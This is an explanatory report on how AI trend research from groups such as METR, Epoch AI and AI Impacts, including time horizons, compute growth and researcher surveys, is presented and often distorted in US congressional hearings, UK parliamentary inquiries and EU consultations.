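# AI trend researchers and their data in legislative hearings and public consultations

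## Who the researchers are and how committees and consultations take evidence

AI trend researchers are people and groups whose main work is measuring or forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Some estimate how much computing power is used to train new models. Others measure the length of tasks that models can complete, or try to predict when AI will match human researchers. Lawmakers and officials in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have used these figures when deciding whether and how to regulate AI. They sometimes get the figures directly from the researchers and sometimes from other witnesses who reuse the researchers' charts.

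Almost every figure of this sort depends on conditions, such as a margin of error, a particular set of tasks, or an assumption that some trend will hold. Legislators rarely have time to check these conditions themselves, so it matters what sort of figure they receive and how the procedure for taking evidence affects it.

### The research groups

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests AI agents, which are models that use a computer to carry out a task over many steps. Donations pay for most of its work. The donors include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations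 from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a large amount of free model access that the companies provide.

Epoch AI gathers data on models, chips, data centres and training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It started in April 2022 as Epoch, initially funded by a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving has remained its main donor, providing about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million in larger donations itemised on Epoch AI's *Funders* page up to October 2026. Epoch AI also does paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and for the UK government and the EU AI Office. It holds some semiconductor and AI stocks. It does not lobby or recommend policies, but it does describe what a policy would do, such as how many developers a legal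 threshold on training compute would cover.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who publish in the top AI conferences and journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the earlier rounds, which had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Open Philanthropy has paid for part of the project's work, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

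The AI Futures Project writes scenario forecasts, which are detailed stories of one possible future, usually published with separate probability estimates. The best known is *AI 2027*, from April 2025. The group's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. Its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic body, and from one major individual donor it does not name. In a September 2025 fundraising update, the group put the fund's latest grant at $1.44 million and recent private gifts at $3.05 million. Unlike Epoch, it openly recommends policy, and a later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, illustrates what it wants the US government to do.

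The Forecasting Research Institute runs tournaments in which many people put probabilities on the same questions. Open Philanthropy names the psychologist Philip Tetlock as the institute's chief scientist and lists $6.3 million in early support. Good Ventures lists another $10.08 million over three years from February 2025 on its *Forecasting Research Institute* grant page. Open Philanthropy gave a further $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts who forecast capabilities, adoption and economic effects.

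One grant-maker has supported at least three of the five groups. This shared funding does not make their numbers wrong, and the groups use quite different methods, but a committee that hears from two of them may be hearing from groups with the same funder. Public bodies in London and Brussels also pay some of the researchers whose evidence parliamentary committees and Commission officials later read.

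### The time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out how its staff arrive at the number. They assemble more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They pay professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. (Where no reliable human time exists, they use an expert's estimate.) The model then attempts each task six times. Finally they fit a logistic curve, which in its usual form is

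P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. METR rejects the most common misreading, that the model can run for two hours on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. A model can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. If it solves a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row, it is still doing one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each have solved one.

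A model with a two-hour horizon also cannot necessarily be trusted with two-hour jobs. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. One of the measure's originators wrote, in a list of limitations that METR (2026) published in January, that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Measuring a horizon at 99% success would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, far more than METR has.

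Time horizons also depend on which tasks are measured. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the human baseline is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who knows the project. AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it. Horizons also vary widely between domains, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

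The figure for any single model is also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By May 2026 models had outgrown the task set, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended the task set that November with work that would take people far longer. They also tried work that calls for judgement, where the results were weaker. The models produced no new AI evaluations that METR's staff considered useful when asked to design them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

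### Four kinds of product

The groups' work reaches legislators as measured trends, extrapolations, survey results and personal probability estimates. All four can appear on a slide or in testimony as a number with a date, but they support very different claims.

A **measured trend** describes what has already happened. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This doubling time depends on the starting date and the task set. On the original tasks, METR (2026) calculated 196 days for the whole period and 165 days counting only from 2023. With an enlarged task set, the whole-period estimate was almost unchanged, but the estimate from 2023 fell to 131 days. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities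 relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

The trend is more reliable than the individual points on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler did not test for the bias that would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. A witness can therefore say with some confidence that models are improving fast on software tasks of this kind, but a claim that a named model "has a five-hour horizon" needs an error bar.

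Even a well-measured trend can be misreported. Newsroom America said the original chart showed a doubling every four months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) restates the original finding as a doubling every seven months, with a possible speed-up to every four months in 2024.

An **extrapolation** extends a measured trend beyond the period in which it was measured. The same 2025 paper extrapolates that, if its results carry over to real-world software work, AI systems will be able within five years to automate many software tasks that now take a human a month. A witness with little time can easily leave out that condition.

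An extrapolation can fail because the trend changes or because it doesn't apply outside the test. So far, the evidence favours METR's trend line, which if anything looks too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, one model's horizon was already estimated at about 12 hours, though the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer-range forecasts are very sensitive to small changes in assumptions. The AI Futures Project's model includes a setting for how much harder or easier each successive doubling gets, and METR noted that this setting alone can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

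The second problem, which is harder to dismiss, is that test results may not apply to the workplace. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam takes this as evidence that the charts are wrong. But METR has itself reported that models do worse on messier work, so the gap seems to be much stronger evidence against applying test results to the workplace than against the trend on the tests. This still matters to a committee on jobs or the economy, which wants to apply the results to the workplace.

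A **survey result** reports what a group of people believed when asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) draws on the 2,778 researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey. In aggregate, they gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would become fully automatable by 2116. Those dates are 69 years apart, although the questions sound nearly alike. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted just a year before. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI researchers take very capable AI seriously and disagree widely about when it will come, but poor evidence for any particular year. A speech that cites 2047 without the question, or without 2116, gives its audience little information.

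According to Scientific American, some AI researchers objected that the framing of the questions and the funders' known concern about AI risk tilted the results towards alarm. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the survey asked about outcomes like human extinction in four wordings, and that the median answer in 2023 was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This fairly answers the charge that one loaded question produced the result. It does not show that the respondents have any special skill at forecasting, which they may not gain from publishing papers on machine learning.

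A **personal probability** is the judgement of a named person or a small team. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They also expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. Their largest single piece of evidence was METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a probability of under 4% to an AI-driven speed-up of the size they now infer from that estimate.

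That swing can be read as honest updating or as a sign of how loosely the forecasts are tied to evidence, and both readings have some merit. Legislators can take a probability of this kind as a sign that well-informed people consider an outcome likely enough to plan for, but not as a measurement. The forecasters' other views are also relevant, since in the same post they call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. Their forecast also draws on METR's work, so legislators who receive both the METR estimate and the AI Futures forecast at a hearing have largely received the same evidence twice.

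Personal probabilities have the advantage that others can check them later. In a published forecast from January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median guess of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March, one model had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the software forecasts much too conservative. Tournaments like those of the Forecasting Research Institute allow the same kind of check on many forecasters at once.

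### The US Congress and US agencies

In Congress, the parties choose the witnesses. The chair of a committee or subcommittee, who belongs to the majority party, sets the subject and invites most of the panel. The minority usually gets fewer witnesses, often only one in the House. A trend researcher therefore appears because one side expects the testimony to be useful. Much of the time, no trend researcher appears, and an executive or a think-tank analyst presents the data instead.

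Witnesses file written testimony beforehand, which can run to many pages and include footnotes and error bars. They then speak for about five minutes, perhaps 700 words, so they may leave out details such as confidence intervals. Members question the panel in turn for about five minutes each, including the time witnesses take to answer. A member who wants a yes or a date therefore has good reason to interrupt a witness who is explaining what a 50% success rate means. Members can send further questions in writing afterwards, and the replies go into the printed record, which few people read. House witnesses from outside government also file a disclosure form. It asks about money from the US and foreign governments, so researchers need not name a private foundation that funds them.

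Most hearings do not lead to a committee report, in which the committee adopts and publishes findings and recommendations. So when two witnesses give incompatible dates, nobody has to reconcile them. Both dates stay in the transcript, and a member can later quote either one in a speech or press release.

Federal agencies also take evidence through requests for information, which are published invitations to comment on a policy question. Anyone may respond at length and include every qualification. The law requires an agency to answer significant comments when it makes a binding rule, but not when it issues a request for information. The agency may therefore use a figure in its policy document without the conditions or the source, or ignore the figure altogether. The doubling time of the time horizon was submitted to a White House consultation in this way in 2025.

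### UK parliamentary committees

A UK committee opens an inquiry by publishing a call for evidence, which lists the questions it wants answered. Individuals, companies and research groups send in written evidence, and the committee publishes most of it. It then invites some of them, and others, to give oral evidence by answering members' questions in a recorded session. Members from all parties usually work from the same list of suggested questions, drafted by the committee's staff. Witnesses seldom make a long opening statement, and a single panel can last an hour or more, so members have time to ask follow-up questions about what a number means.

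The inquiry normally ends in a report that cites the evidence in footnotes and that members try to agree on unanimously. The government is expected to respond within about two months. Readers can therefore often trace a submission to a sentence in the report and then to a minister's reply, which is rarely possible in Congress.

Caveats also get lost at several points along that trail. A committee that asks in its call for evidence how AI will change employment over ten years invites researchers to extrapolate, even though they may have measured only software tasks. When the committee drafts its report, members who disagree can more easily unite behind "AI capabilities are advancing rapidly" than behind a doubling time with its range, so the number may drop out while the conclusion it supported stays in. The government then responds to the recommendations, and it can accept or reject one that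 rests on a weak extrapolation without addressing the forecast.

### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and writes much of the detailed guidance under them. Anyone can respond to its open consultations through a public website, typically for twelve weeks when the Commission is preparing a major proposal. It also runs targeted consultations, often shorter, for people with a particular stake or expertise, such as AI developers, academics and civil society groups. Most of this is done in writing, and respondents may never be questioned about the figures they submit.

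The questionnaire's format restricts how researchers can present evidence. Many questions offer a fixed list of answers, and the free-text boxes often have a character limit, so a researcher who thinks a threshold is right for this year's models but wrong for next year's may have to tick "agree" or "disagree" and explain the rest in a few lines. Researchers can usually attach longer position papers. Commission staff then publish a summary, which tends to group responses by type of respondent and report that most companies favoured one option and some academics another, without giving a careful estimate of training compute more weight than an unsupported opinion.

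The law itself is the last place where an estimate's uncertainty is lost. A rule that applies above a certain amount of training compute must set one number, and a company must be able to tell whether a model is above it. Lawmakers can choose that number using an estimate that was uncertain by a factor of two or three when a researcher submitted it, but they can't include the range in the legal text.

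## The US Congress in 2023 and 2024: early hearings and the House task force report

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, committees in both chambers of Congress held hearings on AI. Two of the 2023 hearings had witnesses with a professional background in forecasting. The House Science Committee heard five witnesses on 22 June, and a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee heard three on 19 September. None of the eight worked for a group that mainly measures AI progress, and nobody at either hearing mentioned AI Impacts or Epoch. The witnesses came closest to trend data with a proposed threshold on training compute and an extrapolation of Moore's law, and no member asked about either.

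### Witnesses with a forecasting background

Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott were from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. Dewey Murdick, who spoke at both hearings, ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). All three had worked at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies.

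Matheny had been IARPA's director. Before that he managed its ACE programme, an early-2010s tournament in which research teams competed to forecast world events. Philip Tetlock, now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, led the winning team. Murdick had helped to set up an IARPA office for anticipatory intelligence. Alstott (2023) told the Senate in written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, that his IARPA portfolio had included science and technology forecasting.

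The three mostly recommended ways to notice new capabilities early, such as tests before release, incident reports and a duty to report large training runs. People who have watched many forecasts fail may well prefer this approach. But none of the three gave Congress a dated, checkable forecast like those from forecasting tournaments, which left members without any estimate of how fast AI was advancing.

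The three were also less independent of each other than they appear from the witness lists. Matheny was CSET's founding director, and CSET began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. Alstott said his testimony built on Matheny's, so the compute threshold in both is a single RAND proposal.

### The House Science Committee, June 2023

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) is an unofficial text of the June hearing. The chair, Oklahoma Republican Frank Lucas, had set the subject as how to support AI innovation in the national interest. Matheny made five recommendations in his five minutes, including that companies should have to report very large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, for example those involving more than 10^26 operations. He didn't compare that number with existing models or estimate when companies would reach it.

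Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat and a doctor, came closest to asking for a forecast. She asked which technical benchmarks AI would have to meet over the next two, five and ten years for patients to benefit. Matheny replied that the Food and Drug Administration and the public health insurance programmes needed a way to judge whether new tools improved on current practice, but he gave no benchmarks or dates. Caraveo then asked about patients' trust.

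Lucas asked whether existing agencies should regulate particular uses of AI, or whether Congress should restrict its development more broadly. Matheny said that with large models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases", which made testing essential. His argument assumes only that large models will sometimes do things nobody planned for. It is hard to refute because it doesn't depend on a date, but that also means a committee can't use it to judge whether it has one year or ten to set up the testing.

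Lucas cited a Stanford ranking of universities by the number of AI papers they published, in which Chinese universities took nine of the top ten places. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, referred to the ranking again and asked Murdick how worried he was about the pace of Chinese progress. Murdick answered that people start with papers because papers are easy to count. He said that patents, investment, talent and job postings also matter, and that a country with more than four times the US population will lead on many raw totals.

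In that exchange, a witness explained what a trend figure was based on, which was unusual for the session. But everything on Murdick's list describes the size of the research effort or the paperwork it produces, not what a model can do. In 2023, witnesses had little data on model capabilities to offer. METR did not publish its time horizon trend until 2025.

Other numbers drew no discussion. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said a chip company's chief executive had told him that its new chip was 50,000 times faster, and no one asked what it was faster than. Sceptical claims also went unchallenged. Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow who had worked on algorithmic ethics at Twitter, said that *Terminator*-style scenarios were very far off and that Congress should attend to present harms, such as algorithms that wrongly deny people medical care. She gave no evidence that the scenarios were far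 off, though she had evidence for the present harms.

### The Senate subcommittee, September 2023

The Senate hearing was about threats to national security. At the start, the chair, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, said she was more focused on AI's possible harms than its benefits. Mitt Romney of Utah, the senior Republican, put himself among those "more terrified" by AI than hopeful about it. Alstott's spoken testimony, as printed in the official record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), follows the written version closely but leaves out some of the numbers.

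| Subject | Written testimony | Spoken testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers of AI progress | "continue to increase exponentially" | "continue to advance" |
| Models that should need strict security | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, several times larger than any before | Several times larger than any made today |
| Computing clusters to report | For example, more than 10,000 advanced AI chips | The same |
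| Synthetic genetic material to screen | For example, fragments of more than 50 base pairs | Anything over a threshold length |

He probably made these cuts to help listeners, since few people can picture 10^26 of anything. The cuts removed his only claim about the shape of the trend and a number that someone could have written into a bill. The written claim was already weak because it gave no source or doubling time. Exponential growth can mean doubling every six months or every six years, and those rates call for very different laws.

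Alstott was firmest about biology, telling the subcommittee that existing AI could already help non-state actors carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. Hassan then cited a researcher's claim, made at a Senate forum the week before, that his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to get weapon instructions from Meta's AI. She asked Alstott how serious the risk was. He said RAND was still measuring it in an experiment comparing teams that planned an attack with and without AI, and that he couldn't discuss interim results. RAND published the study in January 2024 and reported no statistically significant difference in how viable the two sets of plans were.

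That result applies only to the models of 2023, and it doesn't show that AI gave no help. Still, it means Alstott's opening statement was more confident than RAND's own evidence justified. Murdick had disagreed in his opening remarks, saying that the information barrier to making pathogens was already extremely low and that measures such as screening DNA orders probably deserved higher priority. No senator asked the two to resolve the disagreement.

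Romney asked how much time Congress had, a question that trend researchers try to answer. He asked it at the end of a long series of questions about which agency should be in charge, and two of the three witnesses answered only the earlier parts. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, talked about how electricity became safe and about the government's shortage of AI staff. Alstott listed departments that could take on the job. The third witness, Murdick, said there was no time to lose in gathering information about present harms, but he said of something like Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, "I think we got some time there."

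Nobody asked whether "some time" meant five years or fifty. Murdick had earlier warned that forecasting was hard, then predicted that most AI systems in the coming period would work in teams with people. He wanted the government to build monitoring systems that would flag critical developments. For quantum technology, he also suggested that analysts define waypoints, so that officials would know which threats had become possible at each stage of development. Applying this approach to AI would have given the government a use for the kind of data METR and Epoch produce, but the senators did not take up the suggestion.

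Allen gave his extrapolation in the last statement of the day. He described Moore's law as computers getting twice as fast every two years for the same price or less, and concluded that in 20 years AI systems would be 1,000 times better. Ten doublings in 20 years do give a factor of 1,024, but Moore's law is about computer hardware, and nobody has a scale on which one AI system is 1,000 times better than another. Allen added that AI had far outpaced Moore's law over the previous ten years. Epoch's researchers had reported in 2022 that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, which would have supported this claim. At that rate, training compute grows roughly a million-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold growth under Moore's law.

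Over 20 years, the faster trend gives a factor of about a trillion, which no one could afford at anywhere near present costs. Epoch's number would therefore have strengthened Allen's claim about the past but made his 20-year extrapolation look weaker. Hassan thanked the witnesses and closed the hearing.

### The 10^26 threshold

The same missing growth rate matters for RAND's proposal. If the compute used for the largest training runs doubles every *d* years, companies will reach a threshold *k* times larger than today's biggest run after

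t = d × log₂(k)

Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the leading model at the time of the hearings. The threshold was therefore about five times higher, or about 2.3 doublings away. A senator relying on Allen's two-year doubling time would have expected the rule to affect nobody for more than four and a half years. With Epoch's six-month doubling time, the wait is about 14 months.

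A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. As training runs grow, it covers more models that are ordinary by the standards of the day. More efficient algorithms, which Alstott lists among the drivers of progress, also let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a capable model can fall below the threshold. The practical argument for using compute anyway is that developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

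On 30 October 2023, six weeks after the Senate hearing, President Biden signed an executive order that used the same number and required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The figure may not have come from either hearing. Both RAND witnesses had recently worked on technology policy at the White House, and officials there could easily have heard the idea in other ways. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

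### The AI Impacts surveys and how people misquote them

No one at either hearing mentioned the 2022 AI Impacts survey or its better-known result on human extinction, though the survey was relevant when members asked how far off very powerful AI was. Researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060, which would have lent some support to Chowdhury's "very far".

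For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About 17% of them, or 738 people, replied. In one question, AI Impacts asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median answer for the worst outcome was 5%. About 48% of respondents put it at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at zero.

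In response to a separate question, a small random subset of respondents gave a median 10% chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In the larger 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording.

About half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but the popular version is that half of AI researchers believe AI could, or even will, wipe out humanity. Changing "respondents" to "researchers" means assuming that people who ignored the survey think like those who answered it. So few people replied in 2022 that the respondents who gave 10% or more made up at most 8% of everyone contacted. The true share could be anywhere from under 10%, if none of the people who didn't reply shared that view, to over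 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't show where the true share lies between them.

The word "believe" is more misleading. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance believes, in the ordinary sense, that humanity will survive. The median respondent in 2022 put the chance of avoiding the worst outcome at 95%. The cut-off also matters, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. Many of those counted at "10% or more" probably said exactly 10%, so a cut-off of 11% could have given a much smaller headline figure.

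The result is still worrying. A 5% chance of extinction would be unacceptable in aviation or nuclear power, and a legislator can fairly say that many people in the field think the risk is real.

### The House task force report

House leaders of both parties set up a Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in February 2024. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, with Lieu as co-chair. Both had questioned witnesses at a Science Committee hearing in June 2023, though neither asked how fast the models were improving. Obernolte objected to the word "trustworthy" because it leads people to think of software as human, and he asked for properties that could be measured. Lieu asked whether large language models could ever make money, and whether federal contractors should have to use the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

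The task force published its 273-page report on 17 December 2024. In *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) describe its recommendations and policy proposals as centred on the global race for leadership in AI innovation. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called the report sober and hoped it would guide later legislation (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). The sitting Congress had less than three weeks left, so any lawmaking would fall to the next one.

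Two of the report's guiding principles were that Congress should proceed incrementally and rely on the agencies that already regulate each sector. Lucas had put a similar option to Matheny in June 2023. That September, Alstott had agreed that existing agencies could in principle handle the great majority of AI issues, but he said no part of government had clear authority over an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed.

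Legislators can defend an incremental approach without a forecast, and the weakness of the available forecasts is a good argument for it. A law based on the 2022 survey's date would have relied on an estimate that moved by 13 years in the next survey. But the approach works only if Congress can act about as quickly as the technology changes. Eighteen months passed between the Science Committee hearing and the task force's report. At Epoch's six-month doubling time, the largest training runs would have grown about eightfold in that period.

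The report looks further ahead on electricity. Its chapter on energy and data centres urges planning now for new power generation and transmission lines to meet growing demand from AI. A power line can take a decade to build, so Congress has to forecast this demand before it arrives, whereas it can put off most forecasts of what models will be able to do.

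## UK inquiries into language models and AI governance, 2022 to 2024

In July 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked the public how large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would develop by 2026. Epoch submitted written evidence, and the committee used Epoch's figures in three paragraphs of its final report. An earlier House of Commons inquiry had started without a question of this kind, and the US Congress got no forecast of AI progress over a fixed number of years from its 2023 witnesses.

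### The Commons inquiry

The Commons Science and Technology Committee opened its inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In its call for evidence, the committee asked how well existing rules worked, how people could challenge decisions that involved AI, and which bodies should regulate it. It did not ask what AI would be able to do in future.

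In January 2023 Michael Cohen, an Oxford researcher, told committee members that superhuman AI could kill everyone. He described what such a system might do once it existed, which did little to help them judge when one might be built.

The committee's interim report of August 2023 listed twelve challenges, from bias to existential risk, and treated compute, one of the twelve, mainly as a question of who could get access to it. Members urged ministers to introduce a short AI bill that autumn because, if it missed the last session before a general election, a law might not arrive until 2025. In the final report, published in May 2024, they asked the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers proved too weak, and neither recommendation depended on how fast AI was improving.

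### What the Lords asked, and who answered

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee listed its inquiry's questions in an appendix to the final report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The first was "How will large language models develop over the next three years?" In question 1(a), the committee acknowledged "the inherent uncertainty of forecasts in this area" and asked what could be done to "improve understanding of and confidence in future trajectories". Question 2 was about the greatest opportunities and risks over the same three years, and how to think about risk. The other four were about regulation.

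Question 1(a) gave researchers room to explain their methods, which the congressional format rarely does. But the committee didn't ask anyone for a probability or a margin of error. Its own introduction also cited Goldman Sachs estimates that generative AI could add $7 trillion to the world economy over ten years and that automation could affect 300 million jobs, without giving a range for either.

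UK Parliament's *Large language models* gives 5 September 2023 as the deadline for responses. The committee received more than 900 pages of written evidence and heard 41 witnesses, none of them from a trend research group. The closest to trend researchers were two investors, Ian Hogarth and Nathan Benaich, who had together written the annual *State of AI Report*. By then Hogarth was chairing the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute.

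In response to the first question, Bean, Kirk and colleagues told the committee in *Oxford Internet Institute, University of Oxford—written evidence (LLM0074)* that attempts to forecast the pace of research were likely to fail. Over short periods, they argued, progress depends on what people choose to work on, so a government can partly steer it through funding. They also wanted better benchmarks, because models quickly reach top scores on narrow tests and may have seen the answers in their training data. They nevertheless expected relatively steady progress as developers gradually solved known problems. They added that the paper behind the technology was only six years old, so they could not rule out another breakthrough on that scale within three years.

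The Royal Statistical Society gave a more practical answer to 1(a) in *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023), proposing a new national centre for AI evaluation on the grounds that good testing would improve foresight. McQuillan (2023), in *Written evidence submitted by The Department of Computing, Goldsmiths, University of London*, predicted that the models' basic flaws would probably cause the bubble to burst. The peers had both this sceptical forecast and Epoch's numbers, and they built their chapter on future trends around continued growth.

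### The growth of training compute

The first forecast in that chapter is that models will get bigger and more capable. The committee supported it with two figures from a discussion paper that the government had written for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023: training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million over the past decade, and the use of training data was growing by more than 50% a year. The committee also quoted Hogarth, who expected compute for next-generation models to grow up to a million-fold over the next decade.

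The growth factors are easier to compare as doubling times. Dividing ten years by the number of doublings gives:

120 months / log₂(55,000,000) ≈ 4.7 months

120 months / log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 6.0 months

Even the upper limit of Hogarth's forecast implies slower growth than the 55 million figure. That limit almost exactly matches Epoch's six-month doubling time, which would produce about one fifty-fifth of the 55 million figure in a decade. The 55 million figure probably comes from comparing the largest training runs at each end of the period, whereas Epoch fitted a line through many models. Both calculations are legitimate, but over the committee's three years, Epoch's trend implies 64-fold growth and the 55 million figure implies about 210-fold growth.

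The committee gave no doubling time, so a reader would have needed to do this arithmetic to notice. It also added a footnote saying computing power is typically measured in operations per second, which is a measure of a computer's speed, not of the total computation used in training.

On the day the report came out, Parliament's web team listed the 55 million among the key figures in *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (UK Parliament, 2024), next to the approximate number of AI companies in the country. The figure originally came from the science department, which now had to respond to the parliamentary report that included it.

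A few paragraphs later, the committee wrote that unexpected leaps in capability were a realistic possibility and hard to forecast, because no predictable relationship linked better inputs to better problem-solving. Its footnote relied mainly on the Government Office for Science, but also referred readers to posts by Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, who had both tried to estimate such a relationship. The committee did not discuss their results.

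### The supply of training data

Epoch's forecast about training data is easier to trace because its researchers published the original in 2022. They estimated that the stock of high-quality text was between 4.6 trillion and 17 trillion words, less than ten times the size of the largest datasets then in use, and that developers would probably exhaust it between 2023 and 2027.

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data* sets out the method. The researchers thought that simply extending the past growth of datasets would mislead, since an abnormal rise in compute had driven it. So they also projected how much compute would be available and worked out how much data a developer would want to go with it. For this they used the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 finding by DeepMind that a developer with a given compute budget gets the best model by increasing its size and its training data in equal proportion.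 The ideal amount of data then grows with the square root of compute:

D ∝ √C

If compute doubles every six months, the data needed doubles every year, and a tenfold gap closes in a little over three years.

The Lords report summarised this claim fairly by the standards of such reports. It said that Epoch expected developers to exhaust publicly available high-quality sources, such as books, news and scientific articles, within three years, which is about the same end date as in 2022. The report omitted "probably" and the assumption about compute, though Epoch may have shortened the claim itself. The committee kept the important words "high-quality" and added that developers would turn to poorer sources or new techniques. It also cited Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind, who said that researchers were working on machine-generated training data but that it could degrade the information environment.

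The Lords report's forecast of when training text would run out was out of date within three months. In April 2024, the month the government signed its reply to the committee, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that enough public text would remain for another five or six years. According to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast*, the estimate changed because the analysts had at first counted only edited text from reputable sources. Epoch's new paper that June put the date between 2026 and 2032. Sevilla also said that the data used in training was growing by 200% a year, against the "over 50 per cent" in the Lords report. Over three years, the first rate gives 27-fold growth and the second about 3.4-fold.

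The revision doesn't strictly contradict the committee, which had written only about high-quality text. But readers would have been wrong to conclude from the paragraph that a shortage of training data would soon limit progress. Committees do not usually reissue reports when researchers change their forecasts.

### The cost of a model, and whether Britain should build one

The committee's cost figures also came from Epoch, which estimated that developing a state-of-the-art model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion within three years. Epoch put the current cost of building and maintaining the infrastructure at $300–600 million, and of renting enough compute to train one model at $40–100 million. The committee reported the figures as ranges and warned in footnotes that infrastructure could add substantially to the development estimate and that it might not be possible to rent that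 much compute.

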